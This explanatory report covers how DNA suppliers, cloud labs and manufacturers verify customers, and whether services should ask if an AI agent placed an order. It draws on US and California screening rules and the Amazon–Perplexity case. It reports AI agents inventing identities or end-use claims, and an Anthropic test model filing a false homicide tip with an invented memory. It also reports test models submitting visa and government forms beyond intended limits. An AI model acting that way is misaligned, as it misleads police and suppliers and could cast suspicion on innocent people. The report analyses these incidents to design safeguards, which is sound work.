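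A bank mostly wants to know who the customer is and whether the money comes from a legal source. A DNA supplier also needs to know who will use the material and why. A genuine passport and prompt payment don't show whether a customer has a good reason to order a particular sequence.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening by DNA suppliers to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Screening software for gene synthesis companies followed in the mid-2000s, and its use was voluntary.

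### How a DNA supplier checks a customer

DNA suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks the customer much more closely.

Suppose a small vaccine company orders a piece of DNA for $600 and the software flags it. A flag alone is no sign of wrongdoing, because vaccine developers often need such material. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) sets out what the US government's 2024 framework asks of the supplier:

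1. **Identity.** For every order, flagged or not, the supplier establishes the contact person's name, institution, address and contact details.
2. **The person.** For a flagged order, it confirms that the person belongs to a legitimate institution, has a legitimate need for the material and raises no red flags.
3. **The institution.** It confirms that the institution legally exists and either works in the life sciences or has another relevant use for synthetic DNA.
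4. **The end user.** It asks whether the customer will use the material or pass it on. If the customer will pass it on, the supplier assesses the recipient too.
5. **The decision.** It applies criteria set in advance for refusing an order, and reports suspicious ones to the authorities, such as the FBI.
6. **Records.** It keeps flagged orders, its exchanges with the customer and the reasons for its decision for at least three years.

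The identity step requires less information than a bank's check, with no date of birth and no search for 25% shareholders. The legitimacy steps are more demanding than a bank's and require judgment. The framework is meant to authenticate the recipient as "a legitimate member of the scientific community", and a university professor can demonstrate this more easily than the founder of a two-person start-up.

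A bank mainly asks about purpose when a customer opens an account, whereas a DNA supplier asks again whenever an order contains a sequence of concern. Asking again is useful when customers may adopt AI agents, because the supplier has a reason to contact the customer even after an agent has taken over the ordering.

This check is weak if the vaccine company's agent placed the order, because the same agent may also answer the supplier's email about intended use. A language model can write a convincing paragraph about vaccine research whether or not the research exists, and agents have sometimes invented identities to finish a task. The supplier should put the question to a person at the institution, using contact details it found independently, and record who answered. The records listed in the framework cover what the supplier asked and decided, but they don't specifically include whether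 software wrote the customer's replies.

### Which rules are binding

Until recently, almost none of these checks were compulsory. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to a shared screening protocol that closely follows voluntary government guidance, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The current version of that guidance, from the US health department, recommends that suppliers verify every customer's identity and follow up on flagged orders (HHS, 2023).

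The 2024 framework added a financial incentive. Researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers that followed it, and suppliers could qualify by attesting that they did. Twist Bioscience's *Regulatory and Quality Information* includes such an attestation, which is a public commitment but is self-reported.

In May 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, describes the replacement, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Federally funded buyers will have to use certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records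 for at least eight years, and screen orders with systems that NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers with simulated attacks. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could change it.

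California made the 2024 framework law on September 30, five weeks before the White House replaced it. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), the act covers anyone who makes screened DNA in California or sells it to a customer there, regardless of who funds the customer. It turns every "should" in the framework into a requirement. Violations can cost up to $5,000 a day, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The act specifies the September 2024 version of the framework, so the new federal policy doesn't change California's rules. A supplier that sells to federally funded laboratories in California will have to follow both sets of rules. Some of the differences are easy to reconcile. For example, keeping records for eight years also satisfies a three-year minimum.

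Congress could create one national rule. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would require suppliers to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy, with exemptions for clearly harmless products, and would have auditors test their compliance at random intervals. Companies could face damages of up to $750,000. A House bill on the same subject has been in committee since its introduction on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass them, and NTI is aiming for a combined bill in the next Congress. A third bill would only support voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

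Industry opposition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to screening laws. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter calling for such laws, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with companies that avoid the expense.

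The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out how sellers should check buyers, but it is voluntary. It also reproduces binding criminal law on dangerous pathogens and toxins, which covers genetic material derived from listed microorganisms, including synthetic material. In January, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported that Britain would consider making screening mandatory and that the European Commission had included it in a biotechnology bill. A Commission proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

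| Rule | Legal force | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | Voluntary | Members, by their own commitment |
| 2023 US health department guidance | Voluntary | Nobody |
| November 2026 US policy | Binding through funding, fully from October 2027 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| California's AB 1864 | Binding, normally from January 1, 2027 | Suppliers that make or sell screened DNA in California |
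| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills | Nobody yet |
| UK screening guidance | Voluntary | Nobody |
| European Commission's biotechnology bill | Proposal | Nobody until adopted |

American rules may affect suppliers abroad before foreign legislatures act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives. A European supplier that wants federally funded American customers would have to meet the American standard, and might find it simpler to screen all its customers.

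None of these rules, as described here, covers how to handle an AI agent. NIST could address that when it writes the verification standards for the new policy, since it is also planning the demonstration project on agent identity.

### Remote laboratories

A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. Customers specify an experiment in software, machines carry it out, and the laboratory sends back the data. Instructions written by software are normal there, as they are with an API, so they are not a warning sign.

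The 2024 framework explicitly counts cloud laboratories as DNA providers, along with contract research organizations, university core facilities, and biofoundries, which are automated centers for engineering biological systems. A cloud laboratory that makes DNA for a customer should therefore run the same checks as a synthesis company. California's act adopts the framework's definition of a provider, so laboratories that make DNA in California or supply it to customers there will be legally required to run these checks. These rules cover synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, but they don't create a general system for approving experiments.

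A cloud laboratory sees the planned procedure as well as the sequence, so it has more evidence of what the customer intends than a company that ships DNA. If the material stays in the building, staff can also stop an experiment partway through and ask questions.

But the arrangement makes it harder to say who the end user is. Suppose the vaccine company designs an experiment and the cloud laboratory buys the DNA for it from an outside supplier. The laboratory is the supplier's customer and its robots handle the DNA, but the vaccine company chose the sequence and will get the results. If the supplier asks whether the laboratory is the end user, the laboratory could defensibly answer "yes" without naming the vaccine company, which is the most important name. The supplier would do better to ask separately who will handle the material and who designed the work.

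Vetting an account once doesn't show who is behind each experiment. A university might open an account that 40 researchers use, each with their own agent. To trace an experiment to a person, the remote laboratory would need a separate login for each researcher and a separate key for each agent.

### Manufacturers and export checks

A contract manufacturer usually knows less than a DNA supplier about the purpose of an order. A company asked to make a bracket sees the drawings, but the same bracket might hold up a shelf or form part of a missile. Manufacturers have no equivalent of the sequence databases that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and for most domestic orders no law requires them to find out what the part is for.

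Export law is the main exception. Whether a US exporter needs a license depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most ordinary brackets need no license for most countries. But even an ordinary product may need one if the recipient is on a government restricted list, or if the exporter knows that the product will go into certain weapons programs. An exporter counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that the product will be used that way, and the government can infer knowledge when an exporter deliberately avoids learning the facts. The EU and Britain have similar controls on end use.

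An exporter that sees nothing suspicious can generally rely on what the customer says. US guidance lists warning signs that call for further questions, such as a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, or a freight company named as the final destination. Unusual willingness to pay cash for an expensive item is also a warning sign, so a supplier that asks unknown agents to prepay should not treat prompt payment as reassurance.

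These signs are harder to interpret when an agent places the order. An agent may not state the end use because nobody told it, or may make up a plausible one. A supplier that accepted such an answer despite a warning sign would struggle to argue that it didn't know better, so it should ask the engineering firm directly.

The customer can also break export rules before it buys anything. Some technical drawings are controlled, and sending them abroad counts as an export. If the engineering firm's agent sent controlled drawings to factories in three countries to compare prices, the firm might need up to three licenses to get the quotes. A $5,000 spending limit would not prevent this, so the firm would have to restrict where the agent can send files.

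Under the 2024 framework, DNA suppliers should also check the export regulations to determine whether a sequence needs a license. The government encourages them to report customers who seem to be trying to evade the rules.

### Where knowledge of the end user gets lost

Suppose a scientist at the vaccine company asks the company's agent to get the $600 piece of DNA. The agent picks a reseller where the company has an approved account. The reseller then orders the DNA from a synthesis company, which approved the reseller years ago.

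| Stage | Whom the next company can identify | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist instructs the agent | The vaccine company, through its account | The scientist's name |
| The agent orders from the reseller | The account holder | Whether the scientist or the agent chose the sequence |
| The reseller orders from the synthesis company | The reseller | The vaccine company |
| The DNA arrives | The delivery address | Anyone who receives the material later |

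Every account in this chain is genuine, but the synthesis company could have excellent records on the reseller and still know nothing about the scientist.

The official guidance covers much of this. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends that suppliers and resellers verify each recipient of material that contains a sequence of concern, and that everyone involved record transfers. In the example, the synthesis company should respond to the flag by asking the reseller who the end user is, and the reseller should be able to name the vaccine company. The scientist's name is still missing unless the vaccine company asks its agent to pass it on.

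This information was often lost before agents existed, because a purchasing clerk who orders for a whole department also doesn't identify the scientist. Agents could make the problem worse. An agent that compares prices may choose a different reseller for each order, so no reseller gets to know the customer. It may also tick a box confirming that the customer is the end user because the form won't continue otherwise. A clerk can do the same, but an investigator can question the clerk about it afterwards.

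The rules treat resellers inconsistently. Under the new federal policy, manufacturers, synthesis companies and resellers must meet the requirements "individually or jointly", according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. If they comply jointly, three companies don't have to question the same scientist, but they need a written agreement on who does the checks. Otherwise, each may assume that another has done them. S. 3741 as introduced names resellers of synthesis equipment but not resellers of DNA. NTI wants the final law to cover every reseller.

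Makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, can also be far removed from the user. They sometimes sell through local distributors, as in a deal covered by SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework asks these manufacturers to use measures such as verified user accounts, get the institution's cooperation in limiting access, and keep track of machines that change hands. The new federal policy also requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This protects against a dangerous job even if the manufacturer has lost track of the user, but it doesn't show whether the scientist or an agent with the scientist's login requested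 the job.

### What could restore the missing information

If the vaccine company's agent declares that it is an AI, the supplier's staff know to direct questions about intended use to a person. For a flagged order, this is the main use of an honest declaration. The declaration may also explain an odd ordering pattern, such as a burst of price requests at night. It does not show whether the vaccine company has a legitimate need, and a malicious customer can leave it out.

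It would help more if the order named a responsible person with authority over the work at the end user's institution, such as the head of the laboratory or a biosafety officer. Any reseller should pass this name to the supplier with the order. The supplier can then check that the person exists, works there and knows about the order. In a very small company, the responsible person may be the scientist who wants the DNA, so the name provides accountability but no independent opinion. The supplier would then have to look for outside evidence, such as the company's earlier research or its investors.

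Suppliers could deal with mistakes and stolen keys by asking the responsible person to confirm each flagged order. That person could sign a short statement, much like a mandate, containing a digest of the sequence, the end user's name, the delivery address and the purpose. A reseller that feared losing its customers to the synthesis company could encrypt the statement before passing it on, so that only an independent screening service could read it.

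The staff time required depends on how many orders need confirmation. Suppose a supplier receives 5,000 orders a month, flags 1% of them, and spends ten minutes on each confirmation. Confirming the flagged orders would take about eight hours a month, while confirming all of them would take more than 830. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with little cost or delay for legitimate customers. Confirming only flagged orders is compatible with both goals. Joshua, Janika and Tessa also warn against disclosures that help a bad actor find the weakest supplier, so suppliers should be cautious about publishing exactly what triggers a confirmation.

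S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. That is sensible for routine work, but an institution's record is weak evidence of who is using its account today. If an agent can order through the account, the faster review should still require confirmation by a named person when the software flags a sequence.

A signed confirmation can't show that the stated purpose is true, because a scientist with a real job and laboratory could lie about it. The supplier would have to rely on the institution's oversight to notice. Testing would at least show how well suppliers handle the cases they can detect. The auditors that S. 3741 proposes could include orders from declared and undeclared agents in their random tests, with the supplier stopping before it made any DNA. The auditors could measure how often staff reached the responsible person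 and how often staff accepted an answer written by the agent.

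## Should a service ask whether its customer is an agent?

When a DNA supplier's software flags an order, the supplier has a good reason to ask whether an agent placed it, because staff then know to put their questions to a person. For most services, which sell less dangerous things, asking might be an easy precaution, or it might annoy honest customers without catching dishonest ones, who would lie.

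### What a service could do with the answer

The main practical benefit of asking is that the service can respond faster when something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes the engineering firm's purchasing agent reorder the same brackets every ten minutes. A supplier that sees only the firm's login will call the purchasing manager, who may be unreachable. If the supplier knows which software company runs the agent, it can also call that company, which can stop the agent for all its customers at once. The supplier can also check for orders the same agent placed for other customers.

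Declarations would also let a service limit how much one operator's agents submit. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May, using the State Department's public web form. The department processed none of them. A limit per operator would catch this, but a limit per applicant might not, since every application can carry a different name.

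A limit that applies only to agents would not stop some surges in AI-written submissions. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform launched to file them. In the published cases of this kind, people, professional representatives and campaigns used AI, and no agent acted on its own. A homeowner who pastes an AI-written objection into a form can truthfully answer that no agent is submitting it, but the municipality has as much to read as if an agent had.

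A supplier that knows an agent is ordering can also choose a safeguard that works on agents. A "Did you mean 400?" pop-up helps a person who typed an extra zero, but an agent that has misread the drawings may just click "yes". The supplier would do better to send the question to the manager's phone, which the agent doesn't control.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In an automated test, Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a tip form.

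Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions. They barred the model from opening or logging in to accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the website didn't describe the perpetrator, and it named a street it had found on the page.

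Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to a White House statement that Curi and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. So Anthropic probably took about ten weeks to notice and another week or two to tell the police.

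Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that no detective read. The limited harm was partly luck, though, because a more convincing tip could have wasted investigators' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

Several mechanisms might have helped:

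| Mechanism | Would it have kept the tip out? | Would the police have known sooner? | Cost to real witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question on the form: "Are you an AI?" | Only if the model answered truthfully | Only if it answered truthfully | One more question |
| A signature that Anthropic's software adds to every request | Only if the website held back signed submissions | Yes, if somebody looked | None |
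| An identity check for everyone who sends a tip | Probably | Not needed if it worked | Some would stay silent |
| Software outside the model that blocks form submissions | Yes | Not needed | None |
| Daily review of the model's actions by Anthropic | No | Yes, probably within days | None |

The question on the form is the weakest of these. A model that had just invented a memory of a street might well have claimed to be human. A signature is more reliable because the software around the model adds it, whatever the model writes. But the tip was in a spam folder, where a signed one might also have gone unread. An automatic receipt would have been more useful. If the website had notified the operator each time it received a signed form, Anthropic could have learned of the tip on July 18.

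The identity check would have done the most harm. People who know something about a murder may be afraid of the murderer, so a tip line will get fewer tips if people must show a passport to use it.

Anthropic controlled the two most effective measures in the table, and neither required the police to ask anything. A stricter instruction alone might not have been enough. In a separate case described by Fortune, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models.

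The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and that this is "not optional". It didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to do so. Such a duty could have shortened the last week or two of the delay, but a company can't report an incident until it notices it.

### How strong the objections are

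A declaration can't work as a security control, because harmful users will tick whichever box gets the order through. The best reason to ask anyway is that many agents cause trouble without a fraudster behind them. Anthropic wasn't trying to deceive the police or the State Department, and it could easily have identified itself on both websites. A false answer can also give the supplier grounds to close an account without having to prove fraud.

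Asking customers whether they are agents only works if they understand the question. Suppose a manager's browser fills in the address on an order and an AI assistant suggests which alloy to buy, but the manager submits the order. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the customer is an agent. "Did a person review this order before it was sent?" is easier to answer and closer to what the supplier needs to know.

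For routine orders from an established account, the supplier has little reason to ask whether an agent placed the order. The engineering firm is responsible for those orders whether it uses an employee, a spreadsheet or an agent, and the supplier can bill the firm either way.

The objection is weaker when no principal wanted the action. Nobody had asked for a tip about a murder, so Anthropic, as the operator, was the only party to hold responsible. Knowing who pays also doesn't help the supplier stop a faulty agent before the bill grows.

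Privacy is a more serious concern. A yes-or-no answer reveals little but is easy to fake, so a service will be tempted to ask for proof, which tends to involve names. Even a record of who uses agents could be sensitive, because a customer whose agent fills in every form may have poor eyesight or struggle to read English. A shop could use that record to choose which customers to overcharge.

The service can limit the harm to privacy by asking about the operator instead of the person. A signed request can identify a software company without naming its customer, and a personhood credential can limit repeat use without revealing a name. Privacy hardly matters for the bracket order, since the supplier already knows the firm. It could matter more than anything the service would learn by asking on a tip line or a clinic's website, where people may come because they can stay anonymous.

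Blocking agents can also shut out people with disabilities. Someone who can't use a mouse may control the browser by voice or with a single switch, and their clicks and jumps can look automated. Others may find an AI agent the easiest way to shop, and a ban on agents would exclude them, even if unintentionally.

Average error rates can hide this problem. Suppose 50 of the bracket supplier's 9,800 human visitors use assistive software, and a detector flags the same 25 of them on every visit. The overall false-positive rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but those 25 people could never place an order.

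Asking customers whether they are agents is gentler than trying to detect agents, provided that a "yes" carries no penalty, because detection can mistake a person for a machine. The follow-up check can still exclude people. A phone call doesn't work for many deaf customers, and a face check may fail someone who can't hold a phone steady. The supplier should offer at least two ways to confirm an order and let customers choose without explaining why, because demanding proof of a disability would create a privacy problem.

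### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A service may also want to identify agents so that it can block them. Before the Comet browser was released, Amazon told its maker, Perplexity, that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's shopping assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

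Amazon argues that a customer can't grant permission that is Amazon's to give. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney largely accepted this argument. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The judge ordered Perplexity to stop and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon, in its appeal brief, called the tool "a textbook violation" of federal and state law.

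Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer. The appeal depended on the related question of who "accesses" Amazon's computers when someone shops through Comet. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's description of the process. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. The assistant also relies on the customer to tell it what to find.

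On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity accesses Amazon, because the customer does so with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Under that reading, a software maker could be liable under a hacking statute if a website objected to its software, even when the account holder had allowed the software to use the account.

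Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. In that ruling, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

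The decision is narrow. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that it concerns a preliminary injunction and is limited to the facts of the case, and that the court didn't set broader principles for AI agents or rule on other kinds of liability. The decision doesn't order Amazon to admit Comet, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it. The court stressed that Comet's assistant can't work independently, so an agent that shops for weeks without direction from its user might be treated differently. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), who advise retailers, call the decision an "early and influential guidepost".

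Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself, but Perplexity knew that Amazon would block it if it did. Few operators will declare their agents to any service that blocks them for it. A supplier that wants honest answers has to treat declared agents at least as well as undeclared ones, for example by letting them skip the CAPTCHA or giving them a direct way to request prices.

### Who decides which agents may trade

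Amazon made its own decision about agents in its store, but many smaller shops may leave that decision to a card network or a company such as Cloudflare. If Visa refused to register an agent, or Cloudflare classified it as unwanted, the agent could lose access to thousands of shops whose owners had never heard of it.

These companies also have their own commercial interests. A card network earns nothing from an agent that pays by bank transfer, so it has little reason to approve one quickly. A large software company can go through several approval processes, but a student with a useful open-source agent probably can't. Moving the decision to a public registry, as Hong Kong's regulators are considering, would remove the commercial motive, but a mistaken refusal might then apply everywhere.

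The best argument for these gatekeepers is that somebody has to vet agents, and a bracket supplier with eight employees can't investigate hundreds of software companies. Competition helps a little, since Visa, Mastercard and Ant will each keep their own approval process and one refusal isn't final. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would help more.

A supplier can also use a registry and still accept agents that aren't on it. For example, it could accept orders on credit from registered agents, and ask unregistered ones to pay in advance and keep their orders below $500. Web Bot Auth makes this practical because any operator with a web address can publish a key. But much will depend on default settings, since many small businesses never change them.

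### Four policies and what they cost

A service could ban agents, ignore the question, require agents to declare themselves, or control risky actions whoever performs them. Loosemore argues for combining the last two. When an agent provides evidence of who runs it and what its principal allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. The service should also apply its own safeguards to any action with serious consequences, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These safeguards protect the service even when an agent provides no evidence.

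This is the most convincing of the proposals because it doesn't depend on recognizing every agent. Loosemore's summary of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but the same briefing acknowledges that a service can't enforce this against software working inside a customer's ordinary browser session. The rule makes sense for a channel built for agents, but on a normal website the service has to rely mainly on the limits on actions.

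To compare the policies, suppose the bracket supplier receives 1,000 orders a month, all from honest customers. Agents place 100 of them, and 60 of those agents would declare themselves. The supplier considers 5% of agents' orders and 5% of people's orders unusual. If the supplier bans agents, it uses the detector from the earlier example, which catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

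| Policy | Honest orders refused | Orders a person must confirm | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban agents | 104 | 0 | 95 customers with agents and 9 without |
| Ignore the question | 0 | 0 | Nobody, until an order goes wrong |
| Require declaration and confirm every declared order | 0 | 60 | Only customers whose agents declare themselves |
| Confirm unusual orders, whoever places them | 0 | 50 | 45 customers without agents and 5 with them |

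The ban is by far the most expensive option because, while some of the 104 customers would come back and order by hand, others would go to a competitor. Requiring declarations would cause problems once the 60 honest operators noticed that the other 40 never have to confirm anything. If the supplier enforced the rule with the detector, it would catch 38 of those 40, but it would also flag 9 people who had nothing to declare.

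Asking customers to confirm unusual orders mostly inconveniences people who didn't use an agent, since they receive nine in ten of the confirmations. At three minutes each, the 50 confirmations a month would take customers two and a half hours in total. That seems acceptable, particularly as they would also catch orders made with stolen passwords and human typing errors.

#### The bracket order

Asking gains the supplier very little on the order for forty brackets, which comes from a two-year-old account, goes to the usual address and costs $4,200. Under a ban, the purchasing manager would have to place the order by hand and would lose some of the benefit of having an agent compare suppliers. Under the other three policies, the supplier could make the brackets at once, unless it chose to confirm every declared order.

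The policies differ more if the agent orders twice. A supplier that doesn't ask whether its customer is an agent might fill both orders and make eighty brackets. One that requires a declaration would know whom to call, but that helps only if somebody spots the duplicate. A supplier that holds any second order for the same custom drawing within a day would catch the duplicate, whether an agent or a tired employee placed it. The check has to come before production, because letting the firm cancel afterward would only move the loss to the supplier.

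#### The laboratory order

The $600 piece of DNA costs much less than the brackets, so a supplier that confirmed only orders above $1,000 would hold the brackets and ship the DNA. Price is a poor measure of risk here, so the flagged sequence has to be what triggers confirmation.

A ban on agents would require a genuine scientist to spend a few minutes filling in the form, but it would add little protection, because an agent with the scientist's login could also fill it in. Ignoring whether the customer is an agent would be worse, because staff might unknowingly rely on the agent's account of the intended use. A required declaration would prevent that only when the agent is honest.

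The supplier should therefore ask about agents on flagged orders, but have a named person at the institution confirm the order whatever the answer. Almost all the people who go through this will be honest. A university scientist may have a ten-minute conversation and wait a day. A founder of a two-person company may wait a week while the supplier looks for outside evidence of the company's work, and may lose an experiment as a result. A supplier could shorten that wait by letting small companies submit their evidence before they need the DNA, so that only the confirmation remains when an order is flagged.
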